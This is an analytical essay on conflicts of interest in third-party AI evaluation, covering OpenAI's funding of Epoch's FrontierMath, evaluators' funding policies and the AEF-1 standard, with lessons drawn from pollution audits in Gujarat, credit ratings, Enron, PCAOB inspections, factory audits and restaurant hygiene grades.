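AVERI took no payment from Google for testing Gemini, but Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group, took money from OpenAI to build FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. The contract barred Epoch from naming OpenAI without permission, and many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not learn of OpenAI's funding until after the company had used the benchmark to promote a new model.

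### What OpenAI got for its money

Epoch announced FrontierMath in November 2024, with problems contributed by more than 60 mathematicians. They signed confidentiality agreements, and Epoch told them not to discuss the problems by email, to prevent leaks. Given these precautions, they could reasonably assume that no AI company would see their work.

On 20 December OpenAI announced its o3 model, which it said had solved 25.2% of FrontierMath. The previous best was 2.0%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. The same day, Epoch updated its paper to thank OpenAI for its support, the first public sign of the company's role. A January 2025 forum post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, complained that Epoch still hadn't told the contributors about it.

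The main terms of the deal appear in Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*:

- OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them.
- OpenAI has the problems and their solutions, except for a planned "holdout" set of 50, for which it would get only the problems.
- Epoch can test any company's models on FrontierMath and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.
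- Epoch needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement. It asked before the November launch and got permission only ahead of the o3 announcement.

Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch apologised in a reply to the forum post, writing that "we should have negotiated harder" for the right to tell contributors who was paying. But by Epoch's own account, the contract already allowed it to tell every contributor that an AI company was paying, and it told only some of them.

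Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they start work, and to publish the same information. It now lists its work for OpenAI on its website, and Our World in Data mentions OpenAI's funding alongside the FrontierMath scores it publishes. These changes address the secrecy, but OpenAI still owns a test used to compare its models with those of other companies.

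### Whether access raised o3's score

OpenAI ran the o3 test itself. In January 2025 Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, wrote that Epoch hadn't verified the 25% figure and was still developing the holdout set. He believed the score was legitimate but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it yet.

A company that has the answers could train its model on them. It could also use the problems to compare versions of a model and keep whichever scored best. The model would then gradually become better at this test than at mathematics in general. Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, but only verbally. That agreement would not have ruled out using them to compare versions. OpenAI staff denied doing either, and nothing that came out in the dispute contradicted them.

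Nobody outside OpenAI could confirm o3's score when the company announced it, though the episode doesn't show that the score was false. Comparisons with other developers were also unfair, because OpenAI, unlike its competitors, could study the problems.

A holdout set helps with this, but 50 problems is a small number. If a model's true success rate is 25%, the 95% margin of error on its score is about 12 percentage points:

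1.96 × √(0.25 × 0.75 / 50) ≈ 0.12

A score of 25% on the holdout set would therefore easily rule out a true rate of 2%, but it would not rule out 15%. OpenAI would also have the text of the 50 problems, so it could in principle pay mathematicians to solve them. An enclave like the one in AVERI's pilot would have hidden both the problems and the solutions from OpenAI.

Some critics had a different complaint, which didn't depend on whether o3's score was genuine. They argued that contributors probably thought they were helping the public anticipate dangerous abilities. But a company that can run a hard benchmark as often as it likes can also use it to improve its models faster.

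### Four evaluators' rules on money

Evaluators differ considerably in whose money they will take. Transluce, a nonprofit that tests AI models and builds tools for overseeing them, publishes unusually precise figures on its funding.

| | Main donors | Cash from AI companies | Gifts from their staff | Free model access or credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | The Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), foundations, pooled funds, individuals | Refuses it | Refuses them from staff of frontier companies | Accepts them |
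| AVERI | Individuals and the AI Underwriting Company, among others | Refuses it from frontier companies | Accepts them, except from executives | Accepts credits from six companies |
| Epoch AI | Coefficient Giving | Works under contract for several companies | No ban in its funding policy | Has a $600,000 computing budget from a donor |
| Transluce | Staff of Anthropic and OpenAI gave 38% of its 2025 revenue | Allows it, but received none in 2025 | Accepts them and publishes their share | Can accept credits and discloses them |

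METR has become stricter about gifts from AI companies' staff. It once accepted them as long as the donors weren't senior decision-makers and the gifts made up less than half of its funding, according to Barnes in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*. AVERI still takes such gifts. In The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*, Brundage defended these donors as people who "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. They may well want that, since an employee who wanted to protect a company would have little reason to pay for audits of it.

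Donations from Anthropic employees made up 32% of Transluce's revenue in 2025, and donations from OpenAI employees made up 6%, according to Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*. These donations were unrestricted, and Transluce refuses any money that would give a funder editorial control. But Anthropic employees may hold much of their wealth in the company's shares, so a report that hurt Anthropic could leave these donors with less to give. The published figures also count only people who worked for a developer when they donated, so they exclude former employees who still own large amounts of its stock.

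An evaluator that refuses a company's cash can still depend on its free credits, although credits can't cover salaries. OpenAI supplied $400,000 in credits for the Hugging Face investigation, which involved a few weeks' work by three people. That is about 8% of the roughly $5 million that METR said in late 2025 each of its main lines of research could use in 2026.

Transluce itself holds no shares in AI developers, and it bars anyone with a significant financial interest in a developer, including through a spouse, from evaluating that developer's systems. Epoch, by contrast, invests part of its funds in chip and AI stocks. Epoch AI's *Funders* explains this on the grounds that the investments will pay off in scenarios where its work matters most. This makes sense as a hedge, but it means that Epoch, which publishes estimates of how fast AI is progressing, gains when investors are optimistic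 about AI.

People also move between companies and evaluators. METR hired the economist Tom Cunningham from OpenAI, and Curi mentions someone who left Anthropic for METR. Banning such moves would deprive evaluators of people who know how the companies work, and qualified auditors are already scarce. A rule that bars new hires from assessing their former employer for a few years is easier to defend.

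### Dependence on a few donors

The grantmaker Coefficient Giving has given Epoch about $47.8 million since 2022, roughly 96% of all the donations for which Epoch publishes an amount. A single grant in October 2026 accounted for $22.7 million of that. Epoch could continue without OpenAI as a client, but it would struggle without Coefficient Giving.

Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who was an early investor in Anthropic. Another of Epoch's donors, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first large funding round and co-founded the Future of Life Institute.

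In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman argues that this pattern runs through the whole field. Billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move among all three. Page Hedley of Guidelight, for example, worked at OpenAI and then ran the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, whose pooled funds support METR. Rajiv Dattani sits on METR's board, was a founding adviser to Transluce and co-founded the AI Underwriting Company, which helped fund AVERI.

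Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if charities funded by investors in BP and Shell paid for a group called "Cleaner Futures" to evaluate the two companies. The question applies a test from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust an assessment materially less.

Bak-Coleman expects defenders to reply that some of these donors have moved their AI shares into charitable vehicles. This removes the donor's personal profit, but a charity holding the shares still has more to give away if the company does well. A better reply is that METR published its harsh criticism of Anthropic's risk report shortly before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public.

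I think Bak-Coleman is right that routing a billionaire's money through a charity doesn't make the evaluator who receives it independent. The comparison with oil is weaker, because investors who wanted only to protect their shares would be unlikely to pay for investigations of the companies they own. Still, an evaluator that gets almost all its money from one source has a problem whatever that source's motives, and could reduce it by capping the share of its budget that any one donor supplies.

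### The charge of a shared outlook

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and careers. Many of its members consider advanced AI one of the greatest threats to humanity, and its donors paid for much of the early work on AI safety. Curi reports that some people have criticized certain evaluators, including people at METR, for their close ties to the movement.

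Curi also reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the leading AI companies. The two complaints suggest opposite biases. An evaluator that wants to please companies would play down danger, while one that shares the movement's fears might exaggerate it.

The same group could have both biases, because they would affect different decisions. A movement's outlook is most likely to influence which dangers an evaluator studies, so it would show up in what the evaluator leaves out. METR, for instance, works mainly on loss of control and much less on discrimination or fraud. Ties to a company are more likely to affect how severely the evaluator judges what it finds, which would show up as softened conclusions.

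The companies and safety officials reply that AI research has always been a small, close-knit field, and that people who have worked at the leading companies are well suited to judge what models can do. Those reasons explain why the ties exist, but the ties can still do harm.

AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from an association of 12 evaluators, provides better evidence against the charge of a single outlook. Its signatories include Joy Buolamwini, known for exposing racial and gender bias in facial recognition, and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who doubts many predictions of AI catastrophe. People who disagree about the dangers can evidently agree on how outsiders should investigate them. But the signatures don't show who receives grants, and critics outside the movement may have fewer donors to turn to.

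The critics also have their own views. Bak-Coleman calls the claim that AI is about to destroy humanity a "crank" one. The White House prefers that the industry police itself, which would make evaluators more dependent on the companies.

### AEF-1 and its gaps

The AI Evaluator Forum, which Transluce founded and chairs, published the standard *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations* on 4 December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance*. METR staff contributed to the standard, and early adopters included METR, Transluce and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio.

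An evaluator that follows AEF-1 must publish a conflict-of-interest policy and disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation. The company under review must not have financial or organisational control over the evaluator. The evaluator also fills in a checklist so that readers can compare evaluations. A disclosure rule like this would have made OpenAI's role in FrontierMath public at launch.

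*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) identifies several gaps in the checklist. One question is whether any evaluator "simultaneously" works for the company or a direct competitor. Someone who left the company last month, or has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. During METR's November assessment of Anthropic, one team member was discussing a job with the company, and the checklist answer was still "No". To its credit, METR disclosed the talks anyway, but the checklist should have included a question about them.

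Scientific journals have long addressed this problem with disclosure rules. *PNAS*, for example, asks authors to disclose competing interests from the previous 48 months. A similar rule would place little burden on AI evaluators, since it would require them to disclose past jobs without excluding anyone.

AEF-1 also doesn't expressly prevent a competitor from controlling an evaluator. Anthropic invested in Goodfire, a startup that studies the inner workings of AI models, and in November 2026 OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors. If Anthropic still owns the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would let Goodfire keep assessing OpenAI. There is no public evidence that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, but an investor in an evaluator might want it to judge a competitor harshly, or hope to learn something from its access to that competitor.

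On the panels that write medical guidelines for the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology, members with ties to a company that makes a competing product can join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations those ties affect. AI evaluators could adopt this useful compromise by letting a former OpenAI employee explain the company's systems to colleagues but not write the conclusions.

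Bak-Coleman's other objections concern family and friends, donors' undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and the hope of future access. Disclosure does little about the last of these, because that hope affects every evaluator that needs a company's permission.

In its open letter of September 2026, the Forum asks for more than disclosure. It proposes that companies should not own or govern the evaluators they embed, or do other significant business with them, and that no payment should depend on the findings. It also asks for protection against retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that would continue after an unflattering report. These protections would make it safer to criticise a company, but the letter leaves open who would provide the money. Depending on what counts as "significant", the limit on other business could also exclude groups like Epoch, which has worked under contract for OpenAI,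 Google DeepMind and xAI.

### Separating payment from choice

If companies pay for evaluations through a common fund, no evaluator depends on the company it is reviewing. The proposal in Tech Policy Press would have the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' industry body, convene its founding members to provide the first money. The evaluators would still depend on the industry as a whole. Because there are few frontier companies, a dissatisfied member could also shrink the fund substantially by leaving. If five companies paid equal shares, one departure would cut it by a fifth. Compulsory contributions would solve that but would require a law.

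A pooled fund also doesn't settle who picks the evaluator. MINT Research reports that when Google DeepMind's choice of AVERI prompted a question about money, Brundage raised the possibility that companies under audit "can pay but not select". The aim is to stop evaluators from competing for business by being lenient. Researchers have tested a version of this rule on pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. The rule would also need a fee fixed in advance, because a company that could negotiate after learning who its auditor was could still push for a lower fee if it disliked the choice.

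The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) combines several of these ideas in a proposed federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from companies and assign an auditor to each job. Accreditation would help with quality, and the fees could support new auditing firms that have no philanthropic backers. The arrangement would greatly weaken the link between a company and its auditor and reduce the field's reliance on a few wealthy donors.

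The fees would be optional, however, so a company that expected a bad result could stay out unless customers or the law gave it a reason to join. The clearinghouse would also depend on the government. The proposal argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies, and it asks Congress to ensure that agencies can still oversee private auditors. An administration that disliked a group of evaluators could try to deny them accreditation. Fixed criteria and random assignment would make that harder, but whoever wrote the criteria could still write them to exclude those evaluators.

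None of these payment rules would give an auditor the right to enter a company or see its models. The code of practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act covers part of this. Developers of models that could pose "systemic risks" are supposed to give external evaluators free access to test them, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). A dependable right of access would do more than AEF-1 to free evaluators from needing to be invited back. But if each company can decide which evaluators qualify, it can still favour lenient ones.

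## Auditors chosen and paid by the companies they audit: evidence from other industries

The proposals to stop AI companies from choosing their own evaluators have not been tried in AI. In 2009, four economists and an Indian state regulator tested a similar rule on pollution audits. They compared it with the usual arrangement, called "auditee pays", in which the company under review chooses and pays its reviewer. Credit ratings, audits of company accounts and many factory inspections also work this way, but nobody has run a comparable experiment on them.

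### The Gujarat experiment

Gujarat is an industrial state in western India with some of the country's most polluted rivers. Since 1996 a court-ordered scheme has required many of the state's dirtier plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

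Under the scheme, each plant hired and paid its own auditor, and hardly anyone checked the auditor's work, although the written rules were strict. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. The regulator could strike off any auditor who filed a false report.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. Taking and analysing all the required samples at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were evidently not taking them all.

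The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers picked 233 of them at random for new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules changed four things:

- Assignment: the researchers drew each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the result.
- Payment: auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
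- Repeat checks: staff from engineering colleges went back unannounced and took 20% of the readings again, usually within a couple of weeks.
- Pay for accuracy: from the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

### What the auditors had been reporting

Late in the second year, the researchers also sent the colleges to a sample of plants still under the old rules. Auditors had reported 93% of those plants as within the legal limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found 59% of them above it. The auditors' figures also clustered just below the limit, with 73% falling between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. An auditor who makes up a number has good reason to choose one just under the limit, because it draws less attention than a spotless result.

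Across all the pollutants, the estimates work out as follows.

| Readings within the legal limit | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| According to the repeat checks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Gap | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

The new rules therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some false reporting continued, and auditors under the new rules still reported a suspiciously high number of narrow passes.

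In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and the same firms reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so better auditors signing up for the new scheme can't explain the improvement. This is encouraging for AI auditing, which has few qualified people, because it suggests that changing the rules can get existing auditors to do more honest work.

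### What happened to pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants themselves. Plants under the new rules polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the research centre that Duflo co-founded, reports a 28% reduction.

The size of the fall in pollution is much less certain than the improvement in reporting. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.41 standard deviations. Nearly all of the fall was in water pollution, and the estimate for air pollution was close to zero. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules also had a large influence on the estimate. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the estimated fall shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. They had good reason to prefer the uncapped figure, since those plants had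 long records of violations, but the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. The plants that cleaned up were the worst polluters, probably because they were the most likely to face severe penalties if an honest auditor reported their emissions. When the regulator's own inspections found a plant polluting at less than one and a half times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases. Above ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70%.

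The threat was credible because the regulator had disconnected about one plant in ten in the year before the experiment. Without that threat, the new rules might have produced accurate reports about plants that kept polluting. Most AI evaluators aren't backed by a regulator like this. Making them more independent would probably make their reports more accurate, but the Gujarat results give little reason to expect that accurate reports alone would change what companies do.

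### Which change did the work

Nobody knows, because the researchers introduced the changes as a package. They had too few plants to test each one separately.

The pollution that auditors reported under the new rules had been falling, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began. This suggests the bonus had its own effect, but it was introduced for every plant under the new rules at the same time, so some other change that year could explain the jump. Auditors also seem to have become more accurate at plants under the old rules after the colleges rechecked one of their clients in that group.

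Duflo and colleagues think the parts depend on one another. An auditor paid from the central pool can still invent readings if nobody checks them. If plants can choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency remains valuable even when the work is occasionally rechecked. Random assignment does little good if the fee doesn't cover the cost of the samples. The 80% figure is therefore not evidence for an AI proposal that adopts only the central pool or only random assignment.

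The experiment also didn't test what happens when an industry finances the central pool and has some say over its size, a question that matters for AI companies. The researchers raised the money themselves, so the plants under the new rules didn't pay for their audits.

Gujarat's regulator approved a version of the reform in 2012 and put it into effect in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the study. Software now picks the auditors at random, so neither plants nor officials can choose them, and plants pay a fixed fee. 3ie's list of changes includes rechecks by academic auditors but no bonus for accuracy, so the statewide scheme differs from the one tested and may work better or worse. Duflo and colleagues also warn that the people doing the rechecks could start colluding with the auditors over time.

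A pollution reading is unusually easy to check because someone else can visit the same chimney ten days later with the same equipment. AI evaluations are harder to repeat, and honest evaluators can disagree widely, as METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol showed. A bonus for matching a second evaluator's result might therefore reward evaluators for following a convention instead of looking for new dangers. A lottery among three or four AI evaluators, some with ties to the company, would also do much less than one in Gujarat, which had more than 30 audit firms to draw from.

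### When borrowers started paying for their ratings

Credit rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Investors used to pay for these ratings. In 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds, and its competitor Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in July 1974. For about four years, the two largest agencies rated the same bonds while only Moody's charged the issuers.

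Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's for the same bonds. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds where its conflict of interest was greater, either because it could expect a larger fee or because the issuer had weaker credit and more need of a good rating.

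The average increase was small, about a fifth of a rating category. Jiang and colleagues estimate that it lowered the interest rate by about a tenth of a percentage point, saving the issuer $51,000 a year in 1974. The saving was still a decent return on a rating fee, and investors received less interest as a result.

However, higher ratings aren't necessarily less accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) re-examines the same switch and finds that agencies paid by issuers became better at predicting defaults, relative to agencies paid by investors. One explanation is that companies share more information with agencies they hire. If so, some of S&P's rating increases reflected good news that outsiders hadn't heard.

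Better information could have raised some ratings while the wish for fees raised others. METR faces a similar trade-off when it relies on companies for access.

### Triple-A mortgages

In the 2000s the credit rating agencies earned a growing share of their fees from mortgage securities, which banks made by bundling thousands of home loans and selling claims on the repayments. Many investors could buy only bonds with top ratings, so the banks needed triple-A ratings, the highest available. A handful of banks arranged most of these deals, and a bank that disliked one agency's rating could go to another. This gave each of these banks far more power over the agencies than an ordinary company that issued a bond every few years.

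The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up after the crash, reported in 2011 that Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it rated triple-A in 2006. Moody's employees told the commission that the firm had come to put revenue and market share ahead of its reputation. The US Department of Justice accused S&P of similar conduct, and S&P settled the case for $1.5 billion in 2015.

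The agencies also made honest mistakes. Like much of the market, they didn't expect house prices to fall across the whole country at once. *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings* points out that banks issued few new subprime securities after June 2007, so S&P no longer had future fees to protect by keeping its old ratings high. This is a fair argument about the delay in downgrading, but it is less convincing about the original ratings, which S&P gave while business was booming. An agency may also be slow to admit past errors for reasons unrelated to future fees.

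Some evidence suggests that commercial pressure affected judgment inside a single rating agency. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of the agency by Griffin and Tang, which looked at CDOs, complex securities that often contained mortgage debt. The team that monitored existing securities judged them more accurately than the team that dealt with new business.

The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) defends having issuers pay for ratings. It finds that even among mortgage securities, those with higher ratings defaulted less often over ten years. This supports the agencies, but ratings can rank securities correctly and still be far too generous. If 20% of triple-A securities had defaulted and 60% of those two grades below, the ranking would have been correct, but anyone who bought a triple-A security as a nearly riskless investment would have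 been badly misled.

Making investors pay again wouldn't remove the problem either. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, an investor-paid agency, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Some investors must hold extra capital against poorly rated bonds, so they profit from a generous rating on a bond that pays well. This suggests asking what result the payer wants, whoever pays the assessor. An insurer that commissioned an AI audit might want a harsh result before setting the premium and a mild one when reporting its own risks to a regulator.

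### The proposal to assign raters

In May 2010 the US Senate voted 64 to 35 for an amendment by Al Franken that would have stopped banks from choosing who rated their mortgage securities and similar products. A board under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, would have assigned a rating agency to give each product its first rating. The bank would still have paid for that rating and could have bought more from other agencies.

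The final Dodd-Frank Act replaced the plan with an order for the SEC to study the matter. The SEC reported in December 2012, and no assignment system followed. Opponents had argued that a rating agency with guaranteed work would have less reason to do it well, and that investors might take the board's choice as a government endorsement.

The first objection is serious. In Gujarat, the repeat checks and the bonus gave assigned auditors a reason to do good work, but nobody can recheck a ten-year default forecast after ten days. The board could have favoured agencies with better records, though those records would have taken years to build. A judgment that an AI model poses little catastrophic risk is even harder to score, since we'd expect a year without a catastrophe whether the true risk was 0.1% or 5%.

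### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Enron, an energy company, used partnerships to keep large debts out of its accounts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was one of the world's five largest accounting firms. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $52 million, slightly more than half of it for consulting and other non-audit services. When Carl Bass, one of Andersen's accounting experts, objected to some of Enron's practices, Enron complained and Andersen took him off the account.

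Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. The following June a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice, after its staff had shredded Enron documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then Andersen had lost its clients and stopped auditing.

Enron's fees made up less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue of more than $9 billion, but the Houston partners who handled the account had much more to lose from Enron's departure than the firm did. This weakens a common defense of auditee pays, that an auditor's reputation is worth more than any one client. A large AI evaluator could have the same problem if one team's jobs depended on a single company's goodwill.

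### An auditor for the auditors

Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit and moved the choice of auditor from a company's managers to a committee of its board. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit supervised by the SEC that inspects audit firms and can fine them. Three former SEC chairmen wanted to require companies to change audit firms periodically, but Congress didn't adopt the idea.

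Companies therefore still choose and pay their auditors. Congress added repeat checks like those in Gujarat, but not the random assignment or the central pool. The PCAOB inspects audit firms with more than 100 public clients every year and smaller ones every three years, reviewing a selection of each firm's audits. The most serious finding, a "Part I.A" deficiency, means that the auditor hadn't gathered enough evidence to support its opinion, though the company's accounts may still have been right.

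*Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* (Thomson Reuters, 2025) and *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (Flook, 2026) give the combined rates for the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC).

| Inspection year | Inspected Big Four audits with a Part I.A deficiency |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 12% |
| 2021 | 16% |
| 2022 | 26% |
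| 2023 | 26% |
| 2024 | 20% |
| 2025 | 8% |

Other auditors did much worse. In 2025 the next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, had rates of 34% and 33%. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reported that in separate inspections of brokerage firms' auditors, the PCAOB found fault with 66% of the audits it selected. Inspectors still often find that auditors signed off on accounts without enough evidence, more than twenty years after Enron.

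It isn't clear what the Big Four's sudden improvement means. *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), an essay on a Columbia Law School blog, argues that the trend since 2022 would have brought the deficiency rate down to about 17%, not 8%. It calls on the PCAOB to explain whether the firms had changed their methods or staffing. In October, PCAOB staff reported continued improvement across a broad range of firms (Bramwell, 2026, *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says*).

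A falling rate could mean better audits, more lenient inspectors or an easier selection of audits to inspect. Likewise, the rise from 12% to 26% may partly reflect stricter inspections. The Center for Audit Quality, the audit industry's own association, cautions in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) that the findings are "not intended to serve as a comprehensive assessment" of a firm, and that caution applies equally to favorable findings. The researchers in Gujarat could rule out a change in the checkers' standards because the same colleges measured plants under both sets of rules at the same time.

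### The PCAOB in 2026

The PCAOB has become weaker. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have folded it into the SEC, though the Senate dropped the provision. Erica Williams, who had chaired the board through a period of heavy enforcement, left that July. The board completed 28 enforcement actions over audits that year before she left and five after. More than 98% of the year's $17.6 million in fines were imposed before her departure, according to Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* (2026).

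Demetrios Logothetis became chair of the PCAOB in February 2026 and outlined plans in June to revamp its inspections (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*). In August the PCAOB was preparing to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*).

Logothetis's plans can't explain how inspectors worked in 2025, and preliminary results already suggested an improvement that year. But when the PCAOB published the final reports in August 2026, it had a new chair, was imposing far fewer penalties and was overhauling its inspections. There is less reason to trust a low deficiency rate from a board in that position than from one that still fined firms regularly. How strict an overseer of AI auditors is will probably depend on who runs it, unless the law sets how many audits it must recheck and requires it to publish how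 it chose them.

### A certificate three weeks before a fire

On 11 September 2012 a fire at Ali Enterprises, a clothing factory in Karachi, Pakistan, killed more than 250 people. Barred windows and locked exits trapped many of them. About three weeks earlier the factory had received a certificate under SA8000, a well-known standard for working conditions that covers health and safety. RINA, an Italian company, issued the certificate after a local subcontractor carried out the audit.

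A Pakistani court later found that the fire was arson and in 2020 sentenced two men to death for it. RINA denied responsibility. No auditor could have been expected to foresee arson, but exits and windows are among the first things a safety inspector should check, because people need to get out however a fire starts.

Under SA8000, the factory hires and pays the certifier. Its customers, mostly foreign clothing brands, rely on the certificate without seeing the building. This one case can't show whether the payment was to blame. The auditors may have been careless or poorly trained, or the managers may have unlocked the doors for the visit.

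Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, separated some of these influences. They analysed nearly 17,000 audits of factories that supply international brands, and looked at which circumstances went with fewer reported violations. Auditors reported fewer when the factory paid for the audit, as the Gujarat results would suggest. They also reported fewer when:

- a member of the team had audited the same factory before
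- the team had less experience or training
- everyone on the team was a man.

These auditors weren't assigned at random, so some of the differences may come from the factories. For example, a factory that pays for its own audit might be better run than one whose customer insists on an inspection. The researchers adjusted for many such differences, but they couldn't count the violations that auditors missed, as the colleges in Gujarat effectively did with pollution.

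Still, three of the four influences have nothing to do with who pays, and acting on them would cost little. An AI evaluator that can't change who pays could at least train its staff well and mix its teams. The finding about returning auditors is awkward for the embedded assessors at OpenAI and Anthropic, who need time to learn how a company works. Gujarat's old rules limited an audit firm to three years at a plant, and US law requires the lead partner on a company's audit to step aside after five. An evaluator could keep its access to a company for longer than that and still rotate the individuals it sends.

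## Public grades for restaurants, hospitals, cars and corporations

Unlike Gujarat's pollution auditors, most AI watchdogs can rely only on publicity, so it matters whether a published rating can change behavior by itself. Studies of ratings for restaurants, hospitals, cars and large companies have found results ranging from safer cars to worse care for heart patients.

### Grade cards in Los Angeles

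In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. Two months later, the county's inspectors began giving restaurants a card after each inspection, with an A for 90 points or more, a B for 80 to 89 and a C for 70 to 79. The county had inspected kitchens for years but had not required restaurants to show customers the results. By the end of 1998, about 80% of restaurants were in cities that required them to display the card.

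Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that diners paid attention to restaurants' hygiene grade cards. Before the cards were introduced, a restaurant's revenue didn't respond to changes in its hygiene score. Where restaurants had to display the card, revenue rose by 5.7% for those with an A and 0.7% for those with a B, and fell by 1% for those with a C. Inspection scores also rose by about 5%.

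Higher scores didn't prove that kitchens were cleaner. A suspicious number of restaurants scored exactly 90, the lowest possible A, probably because inspectors overlooked a violation when a restaurant was a point or two short. Jin and Leslie therefore looked at hospital admissions for food poisoning, which inspectors couldn't influence, and found that they had fallen by about 20%.

*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) reports that nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world have since adopted restaurant grades. Officials or commentators cited that fall in food poisoning in 61% of the debates about these schemes identified in the paper, but nobody re-examined the figure for almost 15 years.

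### A salmonella outbreak in the data

Jin and Leslie compared Los Angeles with the rest of California from 1995 to 1999. Ho and colleagues extended the hospital data to cover 1983 to 2009 and added laboratory reports of illness. They found that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had hit Southern California just before Jin and Leslie's data began. Much of the outbreak apparently came from contaminated eggs at a single large ranch. Northern California had no such outbreak, so illness there didn't fall as steeply afterwards.

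Orange County, next to Los Angeles, had the outbreak but never introduced grades. The table shows reported salmonella cases per 100,000 people.

| Year | Los Angeles | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (Los Angeles introduces grades) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

In 1998 the food poisoning rate fell by about 20% in Los Angeles and 41% in Orange County. Ho and colleagues applied the original method to the other counties of Southern California and again found an apparent reduction in food poisoning from grade cards, although none of those counties had changed its grading policy.

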